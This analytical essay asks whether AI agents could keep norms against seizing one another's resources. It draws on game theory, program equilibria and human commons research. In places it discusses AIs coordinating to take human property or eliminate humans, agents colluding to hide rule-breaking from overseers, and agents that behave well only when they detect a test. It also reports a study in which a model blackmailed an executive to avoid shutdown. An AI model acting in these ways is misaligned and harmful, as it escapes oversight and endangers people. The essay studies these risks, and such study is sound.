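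Salib and Goldstein argue that a highly capable AI might still buy things from people because of comparative advantage, the ability to do a task while giving up less than someone else would. Suppose Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, could do her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Doing the return herself would cost Alice $500 in lost legal work, so she hires Betty. Similarly, an AI that was short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because people do not need chips to work. An AI that was short of energy might not pay them, because people need energy too, and it would do better to take the power supply and let them starve.

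Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails once humans have nothing to offer, which is the case Assadi's argument was designed for. The advantage of their argument is that it can work with only one AI, since an AI that attacks loses the benefits of trade, while Assadi's needs several AIs that have reason to fear one another.

### One agent, or one bloc

Assadi agrees that property rights would not protect against a single AI that could do everything for itself. He judges how likely this is mainly by the chance that AI improves its own software in an accelerating loop. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, whether progress accelerates depends on how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates if this number is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Assadi thinks there may be about a 50% chance that the number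 has been above 1 in recent AI research. But that research had growing supplies of chips and data, which would not keep pace with such a loop, so in early 2026 he put the chance of one at 5–10%.

MIRI thinks it is hard to predict whether one AI will dominate. It adds that several AIs might build a joint successor or inspect one another's minds, so they could trust each other without trusting humans. Assadi replies that even perfectly rational parties hide information and struggle to make binding promises, and that neural networks are hard to read.

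Assadi told AXRP that the risk of a disaster such as human extinction or enslavement might be 5–10% if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not. These were off-the-cuff guesses. He attributed much of the risk that would remain even with property rights to an AI, or a well-coordinated group of AIs, that quickly outgrew the rest of the economy.

### When a coalition can eliminate the rest

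A bloc can rob everyone else without perfect coordination, but it needs enough power to win, and its members need some assurance that they will not turn on one another afterwards. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008).

In a simple version of the model, each party has a known amount of power. Any coalition with more than half the total can eliminate the rest for good and divide everything among its members in proportion to their power. Nobody can make a binding promise, so the winners can then do the same to one another. Before joining a coalition, each party therefore considers whether it would survive the next round.

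Suppose three agents have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them could eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two would then have more than half the remaining power and would eliminate its partner. The weaker one foresees this and refuses to join, so all three survive without any norm or goodwill.

The same rules can be applied to a fourth party with little power, such as humans.

| Fourth party's power | Groups that could win and then stay together | Who survives |
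|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3, 4 and 5 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 1.2 | 3, 4 and 5; 1.2, 4 and 5; 1.2, 3 and 4 | 1.2, 3 and 4 |

At 0.5, the three agents know they will be stable without the fourth party, so they eliminate it. The agent with power 3 raises its share of everything from 24% to 25%, and the others gain in the same proportion. The agents' fear of one another does not protect the fourth party, because eliminating that party does not make any of them more vulnerable.

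When the fourth party's power is 1.2, it can form a stable group with the agents whose powers are 3 and 4. The group's total power is 8.2, so its strongest member has slightly less than half and cannot eliminate the other two. Both agents prefer this group because its smaller total gives them larger shares. The agent with power 4 gets 49%, compared with 33% in a group with 3 and 5. So they eliminate the strongest agent and keep the weakest party. The outcome changes when the fourth party's power passes 1, because it is then just strong enough to stop 4 from dominating 3.

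A weak party can also survive as a counterweight. Suppose the only agents have powers of 4 and 5. Humans with a power of 1.2 keep the stronger agent below half the total power, and all three survive. If humans have a power of only 0.5, the stronger agent has more than half and eliminates the other two. Here, as in the earlier example, the weak party survives only if it has some power.

The model leaves out Assadi's third premise, that a robbery damages the economy. In the first case above, the three agents gain 4% of total resources by eliminating the fourth party. If eliminating it also destroyed more than 4% of total resources, they would do better to spare it. But the model also ties wealth to power, while the humans in Assadi's future own a lot and have almost no power. If those humans owned 30% of all resources, the damage would have to exceed 30% of the total to protect them.

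It also assumes that power never changes, so no agent becomes obsolete. If the agent with power 3 expected newer agents to reduce it to the position of the fourth party, it would have reason to want a rule that protects the weak. Sparing the weak now would not by itself create that rule, because future strong agents could still decide whom to spare based on the balance of power at the time. They would have to check an obsolete agent's record and spare it only if it had spared others when it was strong. This would bring *m* in the earlier calculation close to 1. However, agents could just as easily sustain a rule that counted only robberies of other AIs, which would let an agent rob humans and keep a clean record.

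## Agents that can inspect one another or bind themselves

When the original game is played only once, both grid agents seize. So far, only the prospect of later losses has changed that. But one program can in principle read another's code before either acts, and restraint can then be an equilibrium even if the agents will never meet again.

Suppose each utility submits a program to act for it, and each program receives the other's code as input. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) starts from a solution by Moshe Tennenholtz (2004). In that solution, both utilities submit the same program, which restrains if the other program's code equals its own and otherwise seizes. Conitzer and Oesterheld trace the idea back to the 1980s.

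| | B submits the matching program | B always restrains | B always seizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A submits the matching program** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A always restrains** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A always seizes** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B submits the matching program, A gets 3 by submitting it too. If A submits any other program, B's program seizes and A gets at most 1. The same is true for B, so neither utility gains by changing its program alone. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium among the parties that choose the programs. This equilibrium doesn't depend on δ or on anyone being willing to retaliate later.

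But mutual seizure is still an equilibrium, because two programs that always seize are best replies to each other. The matching program also seizes from any agent that restrains itself unconditionally.

### Programs that tolerate differences

If A's engineers add a single blank space to its code, the two agents' code no longer matches and both agents seize, although both utilities wanted restraint. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives the example of two programs, one in C++ and the other in Python, that would defect against each other only because their code differs. Grid agents would need different code anyway, because each runs its own equipment.

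Critch has the programs search for proofs instead of comparing texts. Each program looks for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other will show restraint towards it. If it finds one, it shows restraint; otherwise, it seizes. This seems circular, because what A's program does depends on what it can prove about B's, and vice versa.

Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, resolves this circularity. It shows that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both programs exercise restraint. If a proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and exercise restraint, making the statement true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both programs exercise restraint. The programs find this proof and exercise restraint.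 Critch's version of the theorem covers programs that can search only for proofs of limited length, as long as the limit is high enough.

Oesterheld's program uses simulation instead of proofs. With a small probability ε, say 1%, it chooses restraint without simulating the other program. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies the result. When it faces a copy of itself, each simulation can start another, but each link in this chain has a 1% chance of choosing restraint and ending the chain. Every program further up then copies that choice. The chain has 100 links on average. A program that always seizes gets an average of 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04 against Oesterheld's program, compared with 3 for restraint.

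With the grid payoffs, ε can be at most 1/3. Above that, the other utility would gain by submitting a program that sometimes seizes. Tit for tat needed a δ of at least 2/3 in the repeated game, and the two limits match because 1 − ε plays the role of δ. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes programs of this kind as simulating a repeated game, and points out that they are easy to write and work even against programs that are hard to interpret. But they support a much narrower range of outcomes than Tennenholtz's approach, which can achieve in one encounter much the same payoffs that the folk theorem allows patient agents in a repeated game.

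Agents that can measure how alike they are may not need to see each other's code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) study programs that see only one number, the difference between themselves and the other program, and cooperate if it is below a threshold. An extra blank space in one program would then no longer prevent cooperation, as it would if the programs' code had to match exactly. However, the number has to reflect differences in behaviour, because replacing the word "restrain" with "seize" changes very little text but can reverse what a program does.

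*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses similarity in another way. An agent that considers changing its strategy treats this as evidence that similar agents will make the same change. Let *b* be the probability that B changes its strategy if A does. If A switches from mutual restraint to seizure, it gets 1 with probability *b* and 5 otherwise, or 5 − 4*b* on average. This is no better than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint if *b* is at least 1/2, so A stays restrained. If A switches from mutual seizure to restraint, it gets 3*b* on average. This is better than the 1 it gets from mutual seizure if *b* is greater than 1/3, so seizure is then no longer stable.

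Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that evidential decision theory endorses it, because A does better if we assume it restrains. Causal decision theory rejects it because A's choice doesn't cause B's, so an agent that reasons causally would seize even from its own copy. Exact copies may also be rare in practice. Language models would need to share the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt, according to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*. Two grid agents with instructions from different utilities would be near copies at best.

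### What a real agent can show

Chassang's farming model assumed that agents could see one another's principles. A real agent's decisions come from a neural network, whose parameters are unlabelled numbers. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, explain why one network can't usefully take another's parameters as input. If two agents, A and B, were to read each other's parameters, A's network would have to be large enough to process all of B's, and B's would then have to grow to process the larger A. Very different sets of parameters can also produce the same behaviour, for example when the units inside a network are reordered. Assadi doubts that sharing parameters would give AIs much advantage over humans, whose brains can also be scanned.

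Lin and colleagues suggest that agents write their strategies as ordinary code, which language models can read. But B would still have to know that A's control system runs the code A published. A utility could publish a restrained program or neural network and connect a different one to its batteries.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) consider agents that can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other agent. They prove that if neither agent randomises its choice of program, the only possible equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game. For the grid agents, this means mutual seizure. B's program can react only to what it sees, so if both agents were showing restraint, A could switch to seizure without changing B's response and gain 2.

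Testing A's behaviour helps only if A can't tell a test from a real encounter. Otherwise A can show restraint in every test and still seize resources in a real encounter. Oesterheld's program has the same weakness if the agent it simulates can detect the simulation.

Complete transparency may not be necessary, though. Duclaux and colleagues simulated a prisoner's dilemma among eight short programs that received partial information about one another. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about an opponent's identity that this information removed. Each program cooperated if its confidence that the opponent was one it would cooperate with reached a set threshold. With an 80% threshold, the only equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty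 needed full transparency to cooperate.

These thresholds are weak evidence about language models, because the programs were only a few lines long. Even for programs this short, a complete search for proofs was computationally impractical, so the researchers proved the outcomes mathematically instead of running the programs. Their machine-checked treatment is about 159,000 lines long, and AI agents wrote most of it.

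### Building an enforcer, or giving up the means

If A and B can't read each other, they could build a third agent together and let it control the link between their grids. Assadi calls such an enforcer a treaty bot. He warns that one party could hide a back door in it during construction, and that a less sophisticated party might not be able to design it or inspect it properly.

B might still accept an enforcer it finds fairly suspicious. If B gets 3 when the enforcer is honest, 0 when A has a back door, and 1 from the mutual seizure that follows a refusal, it should accept unless it thinks a back door is more than two-thirds likely. But an enforcer strong enough to stop any seizure may need to control much more than the link. If a back door would then leave B with −10, B should refuse once the chance of a back door exceeds about 15%.

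The agents could also remove their ability to seize, step by step. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's account of this kind of disarmament, each party verifies that the other has taken its step before taking the next one, and the schedule must never give either a reason to stop. A simple exchange would fail in the grid example, because once A had destroyed its means of access to B's systems, B could keep its access to A's and get 5. But the parties can always achieve cooperation if they can also rule out particular probabilities of seizing. Conitzer and Oesterheld think this suits AI, because agents could take turns committing lines of code that exclude those probabilities. The agents would still need to verify that this code governs the system that actually acts.

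### Language models that read and write strategies

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read strategies well enough to rely on them. They gave models the code of 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

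Restraint could survive an error rate of 12% alone. If two agents play one round, and each restrains only when it judges the other's code to be trustworthy, then with each misjudging the other 12% of the time, two trustworthy agents average a payoff of 2.87 each. An agent that always seizes averages 1.48 against a trustworthy one. But a utility could write its code to mislead the reader, and this would earn it more than trustworthy code if it succeeded more than about 47% of the time. The people who wrote the test programs had no reason to deceive a reader, so the scores don't measure how often deceptive code would succeed.

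In a second experiment, agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played ten-round games with the grid payoffs. They could rewrite their programs nine times, each time after seeing the opponent's previous code and the results. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, cooperative agents to do so without deception or exploitation, and deceptive agents to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote code that seemed designed to mislead. But they did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost only moderately to them.

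That is encouraging for restraint, but it provides little evidence for program equilibrium. The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first set of games and much less afterwards, and increasingly relied on simple reciprocal strategies similar to tit for tat, which work only because each game lasts ten rounds. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to model competition between the three types, both the cooperative and the deceptive type could become stable. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the plain payoff maximisers displaced both. No player in these experiments could secretly replace the program it had shown its opponent.

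Lin and colleagues had o4-mini improve one agent's code in response to its partner's. The pair quickly found the best joint outcome in three simple coordination games, but performed unreliably when they had to collect food together. The agents had the same interests in all these games, so the results show that models can adapt to a partner's code, but not that they restrain themselves when they could gain by seizing resources.

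### Threats and races to commit

An agent that can make its promises credible can also make its threats credible. For example, A could submit a program that tosses a coin to decide whether to seize if B's program always restrains, and always seizes otherwise. If B's program always restrains, A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. Any other program would leave B with at most 1, so B does best to restrain. As in repeated games, the agents still have to settle on one of many equilibria.

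An agent that can bind itself also has reason to do so before its rival. Clifton illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −10. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so each wants to do this first.

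Grid agents might race in the same way to commit to keeping a disputed reserve or to carrying out a threat. With Clifton's payoffs, an agent does better to commit if it thinks there is less than a 10% chance that its rival has already committed unseen. If both agents think that chance is 5% and commit in the same second, each gets −10. Software agents may be able to bind themselves faster than the other side can learn of it. An agent that races also commits before learning what the other agent considers fair, which makes incompatible demands more likely.

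Clifton points out that transparency can make conflict either less or more likely. A country that watches its rival closely may discover a doomsday device before it is finished, and so avoid a fatal simultaneous commitment. But a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it, so closer inspection might also encourage agents to make more threats.

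### Binding some agents against others

Better commitments can also remove a protection for weaker or excluded parties. In the coalition model, agents with powers of 3, 4 and 5 all survived because no two could promise not to turn on each other after eliminating the third. If the agents with powers of 3 and 4 could bind themselves, they could eliminate the strongest agent and keep to an agreed division afterwards. Their shares of the total would rise from 25% to 43% and from 33% to 57%, respectively.

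AIs that could verify one another but not humans could use that ability to coordinate in taking human property. Assadi accepts that his argument from precedent would fail if AIs could coordinate perfectly, but he expects them to coordinate better than people do, though still imperfectly.

Duclaux and colleagues worry about a smaller version of this, in which developers use AI agents to check one another's work. If two agents have both broken the rules and each could gain by reporting the other, staying silent is cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Greater transparency between them would make that silence easier to sustain, so developers might want to limit what such agents can learn about each other. But the same limits on grid agents would make it harder for either to verify that the other will leave its batteries alone.

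## Where the comparison with human communities fails

Some human communities have kept their members from taking one another's property for generations with little help from police or courts, even though people cannot read one another's source code. Researchers have studied how they do this in villages, ranching country, medieval trade, foraging bands and the laboratory. These studies are the best evidence that self-enforcing norms can last, but the communities had advantages that AI agents may lack.

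### What researchers found among people

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases of people sharing something that overuse would ruin, such as an irrigation canal, a pasture or a fishing ground. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she reported that the arrangements that had lasted shared many features. Everyone knew who had a right to use the resource. Users helped to make the rules, watched one another or hired guards who answered to them, and had a cheap way to settle disputes. Penalties started light and became harsher for repeat offenders. In some Japanese villages, a first offender might only have to give the guard some sake, while persistent offenders could lose access to the commons or even be banished.

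In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner had laboratory groups of eight invest tokens in a shared resource that returned less per token the more they put in. When members could neither talk nor punish, they achieved 21% of the largest possible gain. The option to fine one another raised this to 37%, but only 9% was left after subtracting the cost of the fines. Groups that talked once and then chose to have fines kept 90%, though only a few groups did this. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* describes a similar experiment in which the option to punish did not raise cooperation, but agreements that nobody could enforce did.

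Ellickson (1986) studied how people in rural Shasta County, California, deal with cattle that stray onto a neighbour's land. All 28 landowners he interviewed had found someone else's livestock on their property at least once. In some parts of the county, the law made the animals' owner pay for the damage, while in most of it a victim without a proper fence could usually claim nothing. Neighbours largely ignored the difference and held owners responsible everywhere. A victim usually tolerated losing some grass if the owner fetched the cattle within a day or two. People kept a rough mental account of favours and damage, and answered a persistent offender with gossip, then threats, and occasionally by harming the animals.

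This evidence mostly covers small, accidental losses. According to *Order Without Lawyers*, a review of Ellickson's later book, longtime ranchers prided themselves on solving their own problems "except when they lose animals to rustlers." Rustling is the closest example here to seizure, and the ranchers did not rely on neighbourliness to deal with it.

The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Muslim Mediterranean, had more at stake because they sent goods to agents overseas who could steal them or lie about the price. Greif (2012) argues in *The Maghribi traders* that agents stayed honest because a cheat would lose the business of the whole group. When word spread that the trader Abūn ben Sadaqa had embezzled another trader's money, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him, and he complained that a correspondent was ashamed to receive his letters.

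Historians dispute how typical this was. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, say that none of the examples shows that such a coalition existed, and that the traders used the courts to enforce agreements. Greif replies that the secondary sources they cite contain only four disputes of this kind in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. He accepts that courts helped by making cheating public and clarifying what counted as cheating. Goldberg (2012), who reconstructed the traders' business world from their letters and accounts, says they used both gossip and legal mechanisms. The case is therefore decent evidence that reputation mattered, but not that it would have been enough without courts.

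Foragers come closest to having no authority above them. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1993) surveyed small-scale societies and concluded that their members worked to stay equal by criticising, ridiculing, disobeying or abandoning anyone who tried to dominate them, and in extreme cases by killing him. Richard Lee recorded one such killing among the !Kung of the Kalahari. A man had killed several people, so the community ambushed him and the men shot him with poisoned arrows. After he died, women as well as men stabbed the body with spears, so that everyone shared responsibility for the killing.

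Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002) showed that people will pay to punish strangers they will never meet again. Students played the same kind of contribution game as the language models in Teo's simulations, but changed groups every round. When they could punish one another, 78% contributed at least 15 of their 20 units in the last round. Without that option, 76% contributed 5 or fewer. About 84% of the students punished someone at least once, although they could not benefit from it later.

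The people in these cases were seldom strong enough to defy everyone else, and outside the laboratory others could recognise them over time by face and name. Each person made their own decisions and personally felt any punishment they received. Most had grown up believing that cheating was wrong. Most also needed their neighbours and could not easily leave.

Most of these communities also had an authority in the background. Shasta County had a sheriff, the Maghribis had courts, and Ostrom listed a government's willingness to let users make their own rules as one of the conditions for success. In the experiments, players could not steal each other's tokens. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies Ostrom's principles to AI agents inside companies, where management can act as the authority. Two grid agents under no common authority would have to sustain restraint without one, as foragers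 did.

### Equality that can disappear

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal in strength because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or with help. Poisoned arrows made this true of the !Kung, since even a strong man had to sleep near people who owned them. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume considered a case without this equality, in which rational creatures lived among us but were too weak to resist or to make us feel their resentment. He thought that we ought to treat them gently but would not owe them justice, and that they could own nothing without our permission.

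AI agents may be very unequal from the start. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues expect agents to differ in capability, budget, computing power and data. They cite early research in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. They also warn that agents may negotiate so often that these advantages widen the gap between users.

The balance of power among AI agents can also shift faster than it has in human communities. A hunter cannot double his strength, but an agent that obtains twice as much hardware can run twice as many copies of itself. Suppose ten grid agents start out equally powerful and one of them doubles its power every six months while the others stand still. It becomes stronger than any five of the others combined after about 14 months, and stronger than all nine combined after about 19. If the others wait until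 it seizes something, it may already be too strong for them to stop, but if they act earlier, they attack an agent that has kept the norm.

Foragers avoid this dilemma by punishing signs of ambition. Assadi told AXRP that foraging bands expect a skilled hunter to share his kills. If he refuses, the band ridicules and ostracizes him, and typically kills him if he still won't give in. Such bands take from anyone who accumulates too much rather than simply leaving each member's holdings alone. This helps keep members equal enough to restrain one another.

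AI agents might need a similar rule that limits growth as well as seizure. Such a rule would be harder to agree on, because "too much computing power" has no obvious threshold. It would also conflict with the security of property that Assadi wants to rely on, and an agent whose principal wants it to expand would have a strong reason to reject the rule.

### Names an agent can discard

Reputation deters misconduct only if it stays attached to whoever earned it. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied what happens when people can easily change their names online. They describe a woman who joined a support group for eating disorders with an invented story. After members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then to others.

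In the grid example, suppose A can seize from B and then pay a fee *F* next week to return under a new name, which the others will trust. A gains 2 now and pays the fee a week later, so restraint is worthwhile only if δ*F* is at least 2. With δ = 0.9, the fee must be at least 2.2, or nearly three quarters of a week's income from restraint. If new names are free, A gains by seizing however patient it is, because it can replace its lost reputation without paying anything.

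A community can achieve the same effect without a fee by treating newcomers badly. In Friedman and Resnick's main strategy, an established member sometimes exploits a newcomer, which puts up with it because resisting would only make it start again. Among the grid agents, a newcomer would leave its batteries open while an established neighbour took from them, and would get 0 that week instead of 3. At δ = 0.9, this has to happen to about 74% of newcomers to deter A from changing its name.

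Distrust of newcomers also penalises those who have done nothing wrong. Each time, the newcomer and its neighbour get 5 in total, instead of the 6 they would get if both showed restraint. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does much better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. In their own game, the average loss is α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would yield, where α is the share of members who leave and are replaced each period. The loss is about 1% if 2% leave, but 14% if a quarter do. If new versions of AI agents were frequent and each arrived without a record, distrust of newcomers would therefore cause large losses.

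Small groups might avoid most of the loss that comes from distrusting newcomers. They could distrust newcomers only in the week after an established member breaks the rules. If a thousand members each break the rules by mistake in 1% of weeks, almost every week contains a violation. Ten grid agents with the same error rate would have no violations in about 90% of weeks, and could welcome newcomers in the week after each of those.

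A fee avoids the waste of exploiting newcomers, but it burdens poor agents more than rich ones. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters a hundred times more to poor players than to wealthy ones. If the grid agents were as unequal, a fee that amounted to a loss of 2.2 for a wealthy agent would be a loss of 222 for a poor one, far more than the 30 that permanent restraint is worth. An agent that has just seized a great deal of money can also pay the fee more easily.

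Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once in a given community. A trusted intermediary checks who is applying and signs the identifier without seeing it, so the holder stays anonymous but can't get a second one. Members then refuse to trust anyone who lacks such an identifier. Tomašev and colleagues likewise want verifiable credentials as a basis for trust between AI agents.

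The intermediary has to know what counts as one applicant, which is easy when the applicants are people but hard when they are AI agents. Ten copies of a model could be ten applicants or one. If two agents with different records merge, the result could inherit either record or both. An agent whose operator has reset its memory might have the same name and goals but no knowledge of what it did before. The intermediary could issue one name per operator instead, but then it would have to detect operators that set up several companies.

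Copying also lets an agent keep the gains from a theft while its copy takes the blame. A could start a copy under another name, have it drain B's batteries and send A the power, and then shut it down. If the other agents punish only the copy, A loses nothing. If they punish every agent that runs on the same model, they may punish agents that belong to other companies and had no part in the theft.

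Ostrom's graduated penalties are especially easy to exploit by changing names. Suppose the penalty, imposed a week later, is 1 for a first offence and 3 for a second. With δ = 0.9, the first seizure still gains the agent 1.1, but the second loses it 0.7, so an agent with a permanent name stops after one. An agent that can change its name freely gains 1.1 every time, because each offence is punished as its first.

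The grid agents can partly solve this by attaching each record to a grid rather than to the agent running it. If whoever runs region A's grid inherits its record, then renaming, copying or replacing the software does not clear the record, and the utility has a reason to care what its agent does. The same could work for a large data centre, but less well for money and rented computing power, which can move to a new account in seconds.

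### Agents that make the same mistake together

A human community can survive a few cheats because the rest usually remain willing to restrain them. This assumes that people decide whether to cheat largely independently of one another. Copies of a model have the same parameters, so an argument or a software fault that leads one copy to seize resources may lead all of them to do so.

Using one model for every grid makes minor violations rarer and total collapse much more likely. Suppose each of ten grid agents has a 10% chance of becoming a seizer this year. On average, one of them will, whether or not they are related. If they are independent, the chance that six or more turn, leaving no honest majority to impose a sanction, is about 0.015%. If they are identical and turn together, it is 10%. But identical agents also have a 90% chance of getting through the year with no seizures, compared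 with 35% for independent ones.

The same problem affects judgements about who is guilty. If five independent agents each assess an accusation correctly 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time. Five identical agents that receive the same evidence and make the same mistakes are right only 80% of the time, although their unanimous verdict may look more convincing.

Real agents will usually fall somewhere between identical copies and fully independent agents. Two utilities may use the same model with different instructions, data and histories, or different models that learned from much the same text. The agents need to know how alike they are before they can tell how much a second opinion or a second defender adds.

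### Who feels the punishment

When merchants stopped dealing with Abūn, he lost business and felt humiliated. A fine for a grid agent's actions, by contrast, would fall on its principal, the utility. Whether the fine would deter the agent depends on how much the utility's money matters to the agent's goal.

If the agent counts its utility's losses in full, a fine due next week must be at least 2.2 to deter a seizure worth 2, for the same reason as the fee for a new name. If its task is to keep homes supplied and it gives money only a tenth as much weight, the fine must be 22. If it ignores money, no fine will deter it. The utility might then replace it with a more careful agent, but the norm would then be between utilities, which would have to supervise their agents well enough to keep it. A utility may also decide that the stolen power was worth the fine.

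Refusing to trade has a similar problem. If B and its neighbours stop selling power to A, households in A's region, which did not choose to seize anything, may go without heating in a cold week. Their hardship may not matter to A unless its goal includes their comfort.

Punishment also works on people because they remember it. In one of Ostrom's villages, an offender learned from a mild first penalty that others were watching, and could apply that lesson for years. If A's operator reacts to a scandal by restoring an older version of the agent, that removes the lesson along with the fault. The older version may try the same seizure again, and B has to teach every new version the same lesson.

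Operators can also train the next version on a record of what went wrong and send the correction to every copy at once, whereas each human offender has to learn separately. But some language models barely adjusted to punishment in the simulations described earlier, so operators would have to check that the correction had any effect.

### Norms that training may or may not instil

The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment gave up money to punish strangers, and participants in the experiments on shared resources kept agreements that nobody enforced. Many people evidently care about fairness and promises in themselves. This makes a community's norm much easier to maintain, because members refrain from most violations without being threatened.

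Training can produce similar behaviour in AI agents. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to follow written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. In 26 tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found that this belief made covert actions less likely. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

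Anthropic (2025) found a similar pattern in *Agentic Misalignment*. In a fictional scenario, its model Claude Opus 4 learned that a company planned to shut it down and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, but in only 7% of those in which it stated that it was a test. Anthropic did not assign these beliefs at random, so the comparison does not prove that they caused the difference.

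Both studies used models that are now old, so the exact rates will have changed. But ethical concerns rarely restrained the newer agents that attacked Hugging Face. Developers can evidently train agents to follow a norm in most tests, but have more trouble showing that the agents will still follow it when they think the opportunity is real.

B can learn more from a few well-disguised tests than from thousands of obvious ones. Suppose B is 80% confident that A's restraint is genuine and otherwise expects A to seize whenever it thinks nobody is testing it. If A can recognise every test, B's confidence should stay at 80% however many tests A passes. If A would fail to recognise one test in ten, B's confidence should rise to 97% after A passes twenty tests.

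A trained norm may also be easier to remove than one a person learned growing up. Some of Ye and Steinhardt's agents became misaligned after training on unrelated bad advice and insecure code. A utility that wanted its agent to seize resources, or that was careless about its training data, might undo the developer's work without the neighbours noticing.

### Whether the agents need one another

Greif quotes a Maghribi trader who wrote that "people cannot operate without people." A merchant in Egypt had to make a long journey to sell goods in Sicily himself, so losing his partners there would have ruined much of his business. Ranchers and irrigators have to deal with the same neighbours year after year because they can't move their land.

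AI agents may depend on one another for similar reasons. Tomašev and colleagues describe a robot that pays another to do a job near it, because each can be in only one place at a time. The second robot might pay a third agent to find out whether the price is fair. The grid agents also benefit from trading surplus power, as long as their regions don't all run short at the same time.

But an AI agent can often make for itself what a person would have to buy. If it needs a specialist, it may be able to start a copy of itself with the right instructions. In the earlier example of a boycott, each neighbour's trade was worth 0.1 a week to A, so with δ = 0.8, losing nine trading partners would be equivalent to losing 3.6 today, which is enough to deter a seizure worth 2. If A learned to supply two thirds of what it had been buying, the loss would fall to 1.2 and the boycott would no longer deter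 the seizure.

A norm of restraint is also weaker when agents can leave. The Shasta County cattlemen considered putting pressure on Frank Ellis, who let his cattle roam, but one of them told a county hearing that it wouldn't work because Ellis hadn't lived there long. Ellickson notes a widely accepted theory that people who don't expect a long future together are more likely to turn to the law or politics. AI agents with no common authority can't do that. An agent on rented servers might move to another provider within minutes of seizing another agent's resources, whereas one that runs a power grid can't move away from the agent it took them from.

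### Where AI agents could do better

AI agents should be better than people at remembering who did what. Ellickson had to allow for faded memories, and he suspected that a few landowners had deliberately changed their stories to look better. A control system can record every command it receives, but the record is useful only if the agent it incriminates cannot edit it. The grid agents would therefore need to send each other copies as events happened or store the record somewhere neither controlled.

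Developers can also examine an AI agent in ways that nobody can examine a neighbour. Filan pointed out on the podcast AXRP that people could record an AI's training data and look at all its artificial neurons. Assadi agreed that researchers understand these networks better than they understand human brains. But as the discussion of code inspection showed, they are still far from being able to prove what an agent will do, and another utility may not let B examine its agent.

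Patience is another possible advantage. Impatience, old age and sudden needs tempt people to take what they can now, while an AI agent can have a long-term goal. But patience helps only as long as seizing the resources is unlikely to be decisive.

Human communities are also a lower standard for comparison than the success stories suggest. Ostrom described failures, including a Turkish fishery at Bodrum that deteriorated as larger trawlers and charter boats joined the small boats. Greif quotes Goldberg's conclusion that Abūn cleared his name but had little success in keeping or extending his network. When Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) repeated the punishment experiment in 16 places, participants in some of them, such as Athens and Muscat, often punished the people who had contributed most, and cooperation rose much less in those places.

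| Condition | What it rested on among people | Status for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rough equality of power | Anyone can be killed by stealth or by a group | Doubtful, and it may disappear within months |
| Stable identity | Faces, families and long residence | Weak for software, stronger if records follow physical assets |
| Independent decisions | Different minds and experiences | Fails among copies, partly holds across developers |
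| Punishment reaches the decision-maker | The offender loses money, status or life | Depends on the agent's goal and on what survives retraining |
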